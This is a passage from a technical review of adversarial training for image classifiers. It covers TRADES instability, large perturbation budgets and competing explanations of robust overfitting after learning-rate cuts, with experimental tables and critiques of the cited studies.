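A lower learning rate also helped. With β = 3 and batches of 128, reducing the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the number of unstable runs from ten to zero. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, only one of six runs was unstable at β = 1, and none were at higher values of β.

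These runs kept the learning rate constant. When Li and colleagues added the usual learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150 on CIFAR-100, all three runs with β = 1 were still unstable, averaging 28.80% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.82% under AutoAttack. All the runs with β = 3 or 6 were stable. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should not fully trust standard TRADES as a baseline for tasks with many classes. Their counts support a narrower warning, because instability was rare at β = 6, the value used for the best-known TRADES results.

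The diagnosis is gradient masking. Around the unstable networks' training images, the loss surface is jagged, so PGD stops at poor points. Li and colleagues detected this with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which for an attack that ends at the image x_K is

FOSC = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (x + δ − x_K)ᵀ ∇ₓL(x_K)

This formula gives how much further the loss could rise inside the box if it were linear from x_K onwards. A value near zero normally means the attack has converged, and a high value means it stopped too early. The formula would not detect masking from vanishing gradients, because they also make it zero.

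In one run, FOSC began to rise at epoch 102. Accuracy on the adversarial training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on the clean ones, as it does when single-step adversarial training collapses. In several batches, the weight gradient spiked, as did the part from the TRADES penalty, while the part from the clean loss stayed steady. The network had apparently learned to defeat the attack that TRADES uses in training. Some runs recovered without intervention after one batch caused an unusually large update.

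The proposed fix imitates that recovery. Whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold after an epoch, the procedure adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, and it never selects a checkpoint with a high FOSC. On previously unstable seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in stable runs (20.09%), while accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 27.63% to 24.50%. All these experiments used a budget of 8/255, so they do not show whether larger budgets make the problem more common.

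### When the altered image no longer fits its label

At a large enough budget, a perturbation can change an image's correct label. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain et al., 2022) shows CIFAR-10 images altered at several budgets. At 8/255, the alterations are imperceptible. At 16/255, some images begin to resemble another class, such as a frog that looks partly like a deer, and at 32/255 many do. Standard adversarial training still trains the model to predict the original class for all of these images.

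Low-contrast images change their apparent class at smaller budgets, because an attack can darken a region by ε and brighten a darker neighbour by ε, removing any difference of up to 2ε. At ε = 16/255, 2ε is about an eighth of the full brightness range. Perturbations made against a robust network also tend to look like features of another class, whereas those made against an ordinary network tend to look like noise. The conflict between an image's label and its appearance therefore grows as training makes the network more robust.

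Addepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 and tested them at both. GAMA is a gradient-based attack, run here with 100 steps. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) first shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss, then computes the update at the shifted weights.

| Training method | Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | GAMA at 8/255 (%) | GAMA at 16/255 (%) | Square Attack at 16/255 (%) |
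|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 49.03 | 15.77 | 26.47 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.66 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.63 | 19.27 | 27.82 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.64 | 10.10 | 18.87 |
| TRADES with AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 50.06 | 19.66 | 28.51 |
| TRADES with AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.85 | 15.92 | 24.16 |

Plain PGD training at 16/255 gains 11 points of accuracy under the GAMA attack at that budget but loses 16 points of clean accuracy. TRADES does worse on every measure, including robustness at the budget it was trained on. That loss of robustness seems more likely to come from poor optimisation or the choice of settings than from a conflict over labels, because the test, like training, counts the original label as correct.

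Their own method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, tries to match human judgement, which they call the oracle. It builds on TRADES with AWP and starts at 4/255, then raises the budget linearly to 16/255 by the last epoch. Once the budget passes 12/255, it alternates between two kinds of altered image:

- For the first kind, the attack also minimises a measure of perceptual distance from the original, so the image should still look like its own class. The network learns to give it the clean prediction.
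- For the second kind, the attack is unrestricted within the budget and may change the apparent class. The target is a blend of the network's predictions for the clean image and for an image altered at least as much, so the network may partly change its answer.

The resulting ResNet-18 had 80.24% clean accuracy, and under the GAMA attack it had 51.40% accuracy at 8/255 and 22.73% at 16/255. It beat every other network in the table at 8/255. At 16/255 it beat all but the network trained with plain PGD at that budget, whose clean accuracy was 15 points lower. Addepalli and colleagues give more weight at 16/255 to gradient-free attacks, because these tend not to change the apparent class of the image. Under Square Attack, which is gradient-free, the network had 31.16% accuracy, also slightly below the 32.25% from plain PGD training.

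When an ablation removed the treatment of labels (the perceptual term and the blended target), clean accuracy fell to 77.16%, but robust accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 rose to 24.93%, nine points above TRADES with AWP trained at a constant 16/255. Most of the improvement over that baseline must therefore come from the rest of the method, which includes the rising budget and a cross-entropy training attack. The treatment of labels mainly trades some robustness at 16/255 for clean accuracy.

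## Which training examples and labels cause robust overfitting?

Researchers disagree about whether easy or hard training images cause robust overfitting. Yu and colleagues (2022) eliminated it by leaving out easy images, meaning those with a small loss under attack. Other groups blame hard images, whose labels the network can fit only by memorising them. However, these studies measure difficulty at different times, and an image can have a large loss for half of training and a small one by the end.

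### Leaving out images by their loss

In their sweep of perturbation budgets, Yu and colleagues (2022) also recorded the loss of each training image under attack. At small budgets, where they saw no robust overfitting, most images had a small loss. At larger budgets, some images had small losses and others had large ones. Either group could plausibly have caused the overfitting. The large-loss images appeared along with it, and the small-loss images were unexpected because a larger budget should make images harder to classify.

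They tested the effects of removing large-loss and small-loss images at a perturbation limit of 8/255, using a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the usual learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. Removing small-loss images from the start of training prevented robust overfitting, but removing large-loss images starting at epoch 100, just before robust overfitting begins, did not. They got similar results on CIFAR-100 and SVHN and with a Wide ResNet. The two interventions started at different times because removing large-loss images earlier would have made training less stable.

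The "small-loss" category is broader than its name suggests and can include images that the network misclassifies. The threshold chosen for CIFAR-10 was a loss of 1.5, at which the network gives the correct class a probability of only 22%. For CIFAR-100 it was 4.0, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

Removal also depends on the image's current loss, which the procedure checks in every batch, so a removed image can return when its loss rises again. The experiment therefore stops the network from fitting any image closely, including images that were hard at first, rather than discarding a fixed set of easy images.

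A further test split the small-loss images into those that already had a small loss before the first learning-rate cut ("original") and those that reached one only afterwards ("transformed"). The transformed images caused most of the robust overfitting. Yu and colleagues suggest that the attack on these images became weak once the network was robust enough, and that training on them then did harm.

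### Keeping a minimum loss

Leaving images out makes the training set smaller, which itself tends to reduce robustness. Yu and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed minimum-loss-constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which keeps the small-loss images but raises their loss. They tried two ways of doing so:

- Loss scaling multiplies a small loss ℓ by 1.5/ℓ, which brings it up to 1.5. The factor counts as a constant, so the image's gradient grows in the same proportion. An image with a loss of 0.3 gets five times its usual influence on the update.
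- Weight perturbation works like AWP, but shifts the weights only to raise the loss of the small-loss images.

Both versions almost eliminated the decline under PGD-20. In the opposite test, lowering the loss of small-loss images did not prevent robust overfitting and made the network less robust. Raising the threshold above 1.5 also reduced robustness, and training sometimes collapsed.

Loss scaling is poor evidence that a minimum loss prevents robust overfitting, though. Its final network scored 56.87% under PGD-20 but only 26.93% under AutoAttack, where plain PGD training scored 42.08%. The weight-perturbation version is better evidence because it kept its advantage under AutoAttack.

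### One-hot labels on hard images

The group that ran the random-label experiments described in the previous section attributes robust overfitting to hard images instead. Adversarial training normally uses one-hot labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Some images lie close to a boundary between classes, and the worst alteration of such an image may deserve a much less confident label. On this account, the network first learns the images for which a one-hot label is reasonable. Later it memorises confident labels for the rest, and its robustness on new images declines. The group argues that the dataset's original labels are too confident once an attack has altered the image, not that they are wrong.

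An image is "hard" here if it has a high loss under attack in an adversarially trained network. To check that hardness is a property of the images, the group trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked all the training images by loss in each. The rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean identical order. The group also found that robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation budgets, where one-hot labels should be more suitable. Both findings fit the account, but neither shows that memorising hard images causes the decline.

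An experiment with softer targets tested the cause more directly. It penalised predictions under attack that moved far from a running average of the network's predictions for the same image. This discourages the network from becoming fully confident about images on which its predictions have long been uncertain. With the penalty, robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 0.96 points instead of 7.72. But the penalty applies to every image, so the result is stronger evidence that overconfident labels cause robust overfitting than that hard images in particular do.

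The same group tried co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each selects the images the other learns from, normally those with small losses. The fall in robust accuracy shrank to 0.75 points, although the best robust accuracy was slightly lower than with plain PGD training (51.27% against 52.64%). This appears to conflict with the finding that robust overfitting persists when large-loss images are removed. However, the two experiments are not directly comparable, because co-teaching uses a second network to choose the images, while the removal experiment used the network's own losses and began at epoch 100.

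### Training only on easy or hard images

*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ranks training images by difficulty, measured as each image's average loss under attack across all epochs. The easiest images look typical of their class and resemble one another, while the hardest are more varied, and some are ambiguous or wrongly labelled. An image's place in the ranking differed by only about three percentile points between a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet.

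They then trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The images were either the easiest, the hardest or a random selection, with equal numbers from each class. Robust overfitting occurred with the random images but not with the easiest ones. Training on the hardest images gave almost no robustness on the test set, even with more epochs or a different optimiser. In repeat runs at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, the decline in robust test accuracy with random or hard images grew with the budget. Training on the hardest images without an attack still produced a useful classifier.

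Removing hard images altogether would lose useful information. When Liu and colleagues started with the 10,000 easiest images and added progressively harder ones, the best robust accuracy improved, provided that they stopped training early. The harm from hard images seems to come from how closely the network fits them late in training.

### How the harm grows with the budget in a linear model

Liu and colleagues (2024) also proved a version of this result for logistic regression. Their data come in groups, each containing two classes. An input in group k lies on average a distance r_k from the midpoint between its classes, along a fixed direction, with random noise added. A small r_k makes the group hard, since its classes overlap more. The classifier trains on group l alone, and its robust error on group k is then

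Φ( r_k · g(r_l) − ε )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and g(r_l) measures how well the classifier has learned the right direction. Because g increases with r_l, training on an easier group gives a lower error on every group, including the hard ones.

According to a corollary, the gap between a classifier trained on hard data and one trained on easy data widens as the budget grows. Suppose r_k · g is 1 after training on hard data and 2 after training on easy data.

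| Budget ε | Error after training on hard data (%) | Error after training on easy data (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9 | 2.3 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 15.9 | 34.1 |
| 2 | 84.1 | 50.0 | 34.1 |
| 3 | 97.7 | 84.1 | 13.6 |

The gap widens until ε reaches 1.5, halfway between the two values, and then narrows as both classifiers fail. The paper states the corollary without this restriction, but its formula supports the claim only when the budget is small enough. The theorem also limits the perturbation's total Euclidean length rather than the change to each pixel, and it compares two finished classifiers rather than describing a decline during a single training run.

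A second theorem covers nonlinear models and budgets of either kind. For a model that fits its training data closely, it gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the model's output per unit of change in its input. This bound rises with the difficulty of the data and with the budget. A model with a larger constant is usually easier to attack. At a budget of 8/255, numerical estimates of the constant for the ResNet-18 were about 0.15 million after training on the easiest images, 0.94 million on random images and 5.67 million on the hardest. These estimates are consistent with the theorem but don't confirm it, because they are upper bounds on the constant and the theorem gives a lower bound.

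### Images that start hard and end with a small loss

The studies classify images in different ways:

| Description | Loss that determines it | Time of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Small-loss | below a fixed threshold under attack | at each update |
| Transformed small-loss | small after the first learning-rate cut but not before | before and after epoch 100 |
| Hard, in the one-hot account | high under attack compared with other images | in a trained network |
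| Hard, by average loss | high under attack compared with other images | averaged over all epochs |

One image can belong to several of these classes. Suppose image A has a loss of 3.0 for the first 100 epochs and 1.0 for the next 100, while image B has a loss of 0.5 throughout. Image A's average loss is 2.0, so it ranks as much harder than B. By the end, though, both losses are below the threshold of 1.5, which makes A a transformed small-loss image and B an original small-loss image.

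Real training follows this pattern to some extent. When Liu and colleagues (2024) trained on all of CIFAR-10, the loss of the easiest tenth of images fell fastest at first. Late in training, the losses of the hardest tenth and another fairly hard group fell much faster than those of the easy groups, while robust error on test images rose. So the network was fitting hard images during the period when transformed images did most of the damage in the removal experiment.

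The two sets of findings are therefore compatible if the transformed images are mostly the hard ones. None of the experiments above combines the two classifications, so this is an inference. A direct test would rank the transformed images by average loss, then leave out the harder ones in one run and the easier ones in another. If hard images explain the result, leaving out the harder ones should prevent most of the decline.

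Removing large-loss images at epoch 100 did not stop robust overfitting, even though it should have excluded many of the hardest images from then on. Moderately difficult images may be enough to cause it, since their losses can fall below the threshold soon after the learning-rate cut. If so, the harm may depend less on an image's difficulty rank than on whether the network later fits it closely.

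Experiments that change the weight given to each image have not settled which images cause robust overfitting. According to Yu and colleagues (2023), one earlier method gives small-loss images less weight and loss scaling gives them more, yet both reduce robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues (2024) report, however, that attacks designed for the earlier method broke it and that loss scaling does badly under AutoAttack. Their own scheme, which gives hard images less weight during fast adversarial training, reduced the gap between training and test robustness and improved accuracy under AutoAttack. This is better evidence that fitting hard images closely does harm.

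### Removing the perturbation but keeping the image

An altered training image consists of the original image and the perturbation, and either could be responsible for the harm. Yu and colleagues (2023) separated them in a factor ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient at a time. They trained three identical networks until epoch 100, then changed the treatment of images whose loss under attack was below 1.5:

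- The first network continued with ordinary adversarial training.
- The second trained on these images without the perturbation.
- The third left them out completely.

Robust overfitting remained severe in the first two networks and was much milder in the third. Training on the images without attacking them was enough to sustain the overfitting. Yu and colleagues conclude that the causes of robust overfitting lie in the original images, and they repeated the result on other datasets, networks and variants of adversarial training.

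The experiment shows that perturbing the small-loss images is not necessary for robust overfitting. It still perturbed the large-loss images, so it does not rule out perturbations as a cause. Removing the perturbation also makes an image easier, which lets the network fit it even more closely. Each image kept its one-hot label, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the image from the effect of the label.

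Yu and colleagues (2023) attribute the decline in robust accuracy to patterns that are robust only on the training images. To limit how closely the network fits those images, they randomly altered small-loss images until no more than a chosen share of each batch had small loss. With no limit, robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 8.21 points from the best checkpoint to the final one. With a 20% limit, the strictest they tried, it fell by 3.46 points, but the best accuracy under AutoAttack also dropped from 47.77% to 45.18%.

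### Copied labels as label noise

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) argues that adversarial training creates wrong labels even when the original dataset has none, because an altered image keeps its label even if it has become more ambiguous. For example, if the altered images of one class should have their original label only 90% of the time, giving all of them that label is equivalent to having at least 10% wrong labels. A slight distortion can matter a great deal because it affects every image.

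They derive a lower limit on the share of wrong labels. Apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, the limit is

(ε/2) · (1 − q) · (s/L) − (ε²/4) · S

Data quality, q, is the average probability that a clean image's label is correct. L limits how quickly the true label probability changes as the image changes, and s and S are the lowest and highest curvature of that probability within the budget ε. When ε is small, the first term dominates, so the guaranteed noise grows with ε and shrinks as q increases.

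This formula is a limited explanation of the noise. If every clean label is certain (q = 1), the first term vanishes and the formula does not guarantee any noise. The guaranteed amount also starts to fall once ε exceeds (1 − q)s/(LS), although the actual noise need not fall with it. The derivation uses an attack with a Euclidean limit and assumes that a perfect classifier made the perturbations. Real classifiers require extra error terms.

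The experiments are more persuasive. Dong, Liu and Shang altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with an attack on a robust network, then used ordinary training to fit a new network to these fixed images. With an attack budget of 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. It did not when trained on the clean images or on images with Gaussian noise as large as 80/255. This kind of overfitting therefore doesn't require an attack that adapts at every update, and a large disturbance alone is not enough to cause it.

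They also ranked images by how confidently an ensemble of networks predicted their labels. Adversarial training at 8/255 overfitted less on the images with the highest confidence, much as it did on the easiest images in the average-loss experiment. Label noise could explain both results, but so could atypical images, since ambiguous images tend to be hard whether or not their labels are wrong.

In ordinary training, noisy labels can cause double descent, where test error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of epochs grows. If label noise also causes robust overfitting, robust test error should be able to follow the same pattern. With a constant learning rate, it did so for a Wide ResNet with a width factor of 5, beginning to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network only overfitted, and a small one kept improving. On this view, the usual 200 epochs cover only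 the first part of a longer curve.

In the factor ablation, removing the perturbation from small-loss images made their copied labels appropriate again, but robust overfitting stayed severe. Wrong labels on those images therefore cannot be essential to robust overfitting, although some large-loss images could still have had wrong labels.

### Over-memorization as a common cause

In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) propose over-memorization as a single explanation for the three kinds of overfitting in the title. In their account, a network over-memorizes when it suddenly becomes highly confident about certain training images and persistently remembers them, which makes it generalize worse. "Natural overfitting" is their name for the gap between training and test accuracy in ordinary training.

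Their closest analysis concerns ordinary training for 300 epochs, with the first learning-rate cut at epoch 150. Shortly after the cut, the share of training images with a loss below 0.2 jumped by 20%. They removed different groups of these high-confidence images after the cut and measured the gap between training and test accuracy:

| Images removed after the cut | Gap between training and test accuracy (%) |
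|---|---|
| None | 4.84 |
| All high-confidence images | 4.63 |
| Only those already confident before the cut | 5.57 |
| Only those that became confident afterwards | 4.42 |

The pattern matches the removal experiment with original and transformed images in adversarial training, but removing the transformed images gives an improvement of only 0.42 points. The model also retained what it had learned from these images unusually well, as their average loss rose by only 0.01 after they were removed.

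A similar jump in confidence accompanied both robust and catastrophic overfitting in adversarial training. It also occurred on clean images, even though PGD and single-step training had used only adversarial ones. When Lin and colleagues ranked the images by clean loss and by loss under attack, the most confident groups in the two rankings overlapped by about 90%. Their method, Distraction Over-Memorization, therefore finds images with a small clean loss and either removes them or alters them randomly. They report that it reduces all three kinds of overfitting.

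However, robust and catastrophic overfitting may have different causes, even though both would make a network highly confident on the altered images used in training. Only a network with catastrophic overfitting fails against PGD on its training images. Preventing the high confidence could help with both problems, even if close fitting causes robust overfitting and a distorted loss surface causes catastrophic overfitting.

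## Why does robust overfitting follow a drop in the learning rate?

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images usually peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines. Wang and colleagues argue that a smaller learning rate lets the network memorise misleading patterns in the altered training images, and that these patterns make test images easier to attack. Their experiments show that the learning rate matters, at least for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but are less conclusive about what the network memorises. Two rival accounts explain much of the same evidence.

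### Robust and non-robust features

All three accounts rely on the distinction between robust and non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). A robust feature is a pattern that still predicts the label when an attack alters the image within the budget. A non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images, but an attack within the budget can make it predict the wrong one.

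Formally, a feature is a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, it has two scores:

usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ]

robust usefulness = E[ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ]

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) describes robust usefulness as a feature's correlation with the label under attack. A feature with positive usefulness is robust if its robust usefulness is also positive, and non-robust if its robust usefulness is negative.

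For example, if a feature is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, the worst alteration lowers y · f(x) by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The table compares two such features.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 10 | 40 |
| Usefulness | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Robust usefulness at 2/255 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Robust usefulness at 8/255 | 0.19 | −0.75 |

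Feature B is robust at 2/255 but non-robust at 8/255, so the same pattern can change category when the budget changes.

Ilyas and colleagues set out to show that non-robust features are real patterns in the data. They used an attack that pushes an ordinary network towards a chosen wrong class, then labelled each altered image with that class. For instance, a dog image altered so that the network classified it as a cat got the label "cat". A new network trained on these images classified clean test images well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the new labels.

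Later work questions how widely this framework applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features are much less useful than robust ones in self-supervised learning, where a network learns without labels. Wang and colleagues reply that their account only requires these features to be useful for classification. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit weaknesses in one particular set of weights rather than using non-robust features directly. This possibility complicates one of the tests below.

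### How memorisation could help an attack

Wang and colleagues treat adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which updates the weights, and an attacker, which alters the images. Their argument runs as follows:

1. While the learning rate is high, the network cannot memorise the non-robust features that the attack adds to training images. It classifies some altered images correctly from their robust features and gets the rest wrong, so robust accuracy stays roughly level.
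2. A lower learning rate lets the network draw more complex decision boundaries around individual training images. It now gives many more altered images their correct labels.
3. Those images still contain non-robust features of a wrong class. By fitting them, the network learns a false link between these features and the image's own class.
4. An attack on a test image can use the false link, so robust accuracy on test images falls.

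Suppose the attack adds a faint pattern typical of cats to a training image of a dog. Before the learning rate drops, the network classifies the altered image as a cat. After the drop, it memorises the image as a dog and so links the cat pattern to the label "dog". An attack on a test image of a cat can now strengthen the cat pattern to make the network classify it as a dog.

| | Altered training image of a dog | Altered test image of a cat |
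|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | an added cat pattern gives "cat" (wrong) | the attack needs a dog pattern to get "dog" |
| After the cut | an added cat pattern gives "dog" (correct) | more of the cat pattern can give "dog" (wrong) |

According to Wang and colleagues, the new attack is easier because features of an image's own class are easier to find when the search starts from that image.

A simple example makes the second step of the argument plausible. Suppose the loss is ½hw², where w is a single weight and h measures how sharply the loss curves. Gradient descent with learning rate r multiplies w by 1 − rh at each update, so it converges only if r is below 2/h. With a rate of 0.1, it can converge where h is below 20, and with a rate of 0.01, where h is below 200. Lower learning rates can therefore reach sharper minima, and earlier studies cited by Wang and colleagues found that the loss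 surface becomes much sharper during robust overfitting.

The third step is harder to accept in its simple form. If the network generally learned to treat cat patterns as evidence for "dog", it should start to misclassify clean cats. Yet in Wang and colleagues' plain PGD run, clean accuracy rose from 81.61% at the best checkpoint to 84.67% at the end. The false links must therefore apply only to some patterns, or only when an attack makes them unusually strong. Wang and colleagues describe their diagram of the process as over-simplified.

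### Changing the time and size of the cut

Controlled runs with a pre-activation ResNet-18 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 provide evidence that the learning rate matters. When Wang and colleagues kept the rate at 0.1 throughout, robust accuracy on test images did not decline, even in long runs. When they cut the rate at different epochs, robust overfitting began right after the cut each time. The number of epochs alone therefore cannot explain when the decline starts.

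They also varied the learning rate cut at epoch 100, dividing the rate by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20. Robust overfitting always increased with the factor. The table gives results for four factors, measured on a weight-averaged network.

| Learning rate divided by | PGD-20, best to final (%) | Fall (points) | AutoAttack, best to final (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 56.43 to 56.23 | 0.20 | 50.80 to 50.75 | 0.05 |
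| 1.5 | 56.21 to 55.95 | 0.26 | 50.81 to 50.58 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 55.98 to 50.87 | 5.11 | 50.38 to 46.95 | 3.43 |
| 10 | 55.05 to 47.60 | 7.45 | 49.89 to 43.83 | 6.06 |

The smaller learning rate cuts did not lower the best robust accuracy, so the near absence of overfitting at 1.3 and 1.5 isn't simply due to the network having learned too little robustness to lose any.

Lowering the learning rate gradually does not prevent robust overfitting if the rate ends equally low. With cosine and linear schedules that reached the same final rates as the abrupt one, the weight-averaged network ended with robust accuracy of 47.84% and 48.10% under PGD-20, compared with 47.60% after abrupt cuts. In separate runs with the smooth schedules from the 2020 experiments, severe overfitting appeared after epoch 130. By then, the cosine schedule had lowered the rate to about 0.027 and the linear one to 0.046. The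 level of the learning rate seems to matter more than how suddenly it drops.

### Signs of false links

Wang and colleagues looked for the false links more directly, first checking that the altered images in adversarial training contain non-robust features of the wrong class. They adapted the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They attacked training images with PGD-20 at 16/255, kept those that the network misclassified, and relabelled each with the wrong class the network had predicted. Ordinary training on these images, starting from the same network, reached more than 55% accuracy on clean test images, compared with about 10%, or chance level, when the labels were random. The result held for networks from epoch 60, before the learning rate cut, and from epoch 1,000.

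Next, they stored the altered training images that the epoch-60 network misclassified and tested later networks on them. Without a learning-rate cut, later networks classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly. After a cut, they classified most of them correctly. The cut clearly helps the network fit images it had misclassified. However, any network that fits its training images more closely might produce the same result, whether or not it has learned false links.

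In another experiment, Wang and colleagues deliberately added misleading patterns to the training images, altering them by up to 4/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, the reverse of an attack. They continued adversarial training on these images for ten epochs from epoch 100. With the lower learning rate, larger alterations led to lower robust accuracy on ordinary test images. At the original rate, it fell much less. This shows that a lower rate makes patterns found only in the training set more harmful, which is also compatible with the rival accounts.

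Test images provide more specific evidence. If an attack turns a cat into a "dog" by strengthening its cat pattern, the altered image should contain few dog features. Wang and colleagues took altered test images that fooled later networks and found that the epoch-60 network gave them the same wrong label less and less often as robust overfitting progressed. However, the blind spots described in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* could produce the same result, because an attack that exploits one network's blind spots may not affect another network.

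The most distinctive prediction is that if the model classified many training images of dogs as cats before the learning rate cut, it should classify many test images of cats as dogs after it. For each pair of classes, Wang and colleagues compared the rate of each training error before the cut with the increase in the reverse error on test images. The correlation grew steadily after the cut and stayed near zero without one.

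The rates at which the model mistakes each of two classes for the other should then become more equal, and they did. A confusion matrix counts how often images of each class receive each label. For attacked test images, the difference between this matrix and its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), measured by a standard matrix norm, fell from at least 350 before epoch 100 to at most 150 around epoch 200. The same signs appeared with the cosine and linear schedules. These results favour false links over a general loss of robustness, because a general loss would not obviously reverse earlier training errors.

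### Robust overfitting without a cut

In a 2020 run on SVHN, Rice and colleagues saw robust overfitting before any cut in the learning rate, which seems to contradict the account. But the run started at 0.01, a rate that their CIFAR-10 runs reached only after the first cut, and they suggested that this was already below the rate at which overfitting begins.

Their ImageNet runs fit this explanation. As one network continued training at a constant learning rate of 0.001, its robust accuracy gradually deteriorated. Another, trained against l2-bounded attacks, changed little until its learning rate dropped to 0.001.

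The SVHN result is therefore evidence against the claim that robust overfitting requires a drop in the learning rate, but it is consistent with the claim that a low learning rate promotes memorisation. The comparison with CIFAR-10 changes both the images and the learning rate. Training on SVHN at a constant rate of 0.1 would help separate their effects.

In the label-noise experiments by Dong, Liu and Shang, some networks overfitted even at a constant learning rate. How low the rate must be for overfitting to occur probably depends on the network and the data. A wide network might fit its training images closely at a rate too high for a smaller one to do so.

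### Features that are robust only on training images

Yu and colleagues (2023) argue that whether a feature is robust depends on how well the network has learned the data. Early in training, the network has learned the training and test images about equally well, so a feature that is robust on one set is usually robust on the other. As the training loss falls, more features become robust on the training images but remain non-robust on the test images. Robust accuracy declines once these "non-effective" features dominate the weight updates. This explanation gives the learning rate no special role, and lowering it presumably matters because it lets the training loss fall further.

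Limiting the share of small-loss training images reduced robust overfitting, as the previous section described. Under PGD-20, the effect was uneven at intermediate limits, with robust accuracy falling by 4.50, 4.26 and 4.43 points at limits of 80%, 60% and 40%. Under AutoAttack, the fall shrank with each tighter limit, from 6.16 points with no limit to 1.89 with a limit of 20%. These results support a connection between robust overfitting and close fitting, but they do not measure non-effective features directly.

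The two accounts overlap considerably. Wang and colleagues formally define a feature as falsely memorised if the network can make it robust on the training data only after the learning rate drops, while it stays non-robust in general. Such a feature is also non-effective. The accounts differ mainly over the attack's role, since false links require the attack to add features of a wrong class to the training images.

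If false links cause the decline, training on small-loss images without perturbing them should weaken it, but Yu and colleagues (2023) found that overfitting remained severe. This favours their account but is not decisive, because the network still trained on perturbed large-loss images and could have learned false links from them.

### Features shared between classes

In the third account, from Wei and colleagues, the network loses good features rather than learning bad ones. Late in training, it relies less on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

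In Wei and colleagues' main run, reliance on shared features fell after the best checkpoint, which came eight epochs after the first learning rate cut. They found the same decline on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and in a small vision transformer. They also examined images that the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack but the last one did not, using a method that highlights the regions behind a prediction. For one car, the best checkpoint's prediction relied on the whole vehicle, including the wheels, while the last checkpoint's relied only on the curved roof. They acknowledge that the difference is not this clear in every image.

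Their three-class linear model shows why losing shared features could do harm. Let t be the weight on shared features divided by the weight on exclusive ones. Under the worst attack, the probability that the correct class outscores a given rival is

Φ( (μ − 2ε)(1 + t) / (σ √(1 + t²)) )

This probability rises as t goes from 0 to 1. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, it is 88.5% without shared features and 95.5% with equal weights. The paper's proof uses twice the correct variance, which changes these figures, but the probability still rises with t. Shared features help because they provide more evidence for the correct class.

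However, the model does not distinguish training images from test images, a distinction essential to robust overfitting. Dropping shared features should therefore lower robust accuracy on both, but in real training, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Wei and colleagues explain this rise by adding that the network also memorises its training images, so their account depends on memorisation too.

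It is also unclear whether the loss of shared features causes the decline. In single-step training, the measure of shared features fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, which the distorted loss surface already explains well. The measure might therefore drop whenever a network loses robustness. But it does not simply track robust accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, it was much higher after ten epochs than at the end of training, even though robust accuracy was 36.9% after ten epochs and 42.5% at the end.

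Soft labels leave some probability for other classes. Wei and colleagues trained a network partly on soft labels predicted by another network and found little difference in shared features between the best and last checkpoints. In their linear model, with a weight penalty of λ = 1, moving a tenth of the training objective from the correct class to the others raises the shared weight in the example above from 0.32 to 0.39. But soft labels should also discourage false links, so their success does not favour one account over another.

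### Predictions that separate the accounts

All three accounts can explain why robust overfitting rises and then falls as the budget increases, so that curve does not help choose between them. They differ more in their predictions about when overfitting starts and which test errors increase. Some of these predictions are inferences, because only Wang and colleagues discuss particular pairs of classes in this way.

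| Account | When overfitting should start | Errors that should increase on attacked test images |
|---|---|---|
| False links | when the learning rate is low enough to memorise the added features | the reverse of earlier training errors |
| Features robust only on training images | when the network fits training images much better than test images | no particular pairs of classes |
| Loss of shared features | when the training loss is low enough for shared features to become a cost | errors between classes that do not share the lost feature |

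The third account's prediction about errors comes from its linear model. Wheels separate both cars and trucks from animals, so a network that ignores wheels should confuse cars with animals more often. The false-link account predicts more errors between classes that the network already confused. So far, the class-pair measurements fit the false-link account best, but Wang and colleagues did not measure shared features in those networks.

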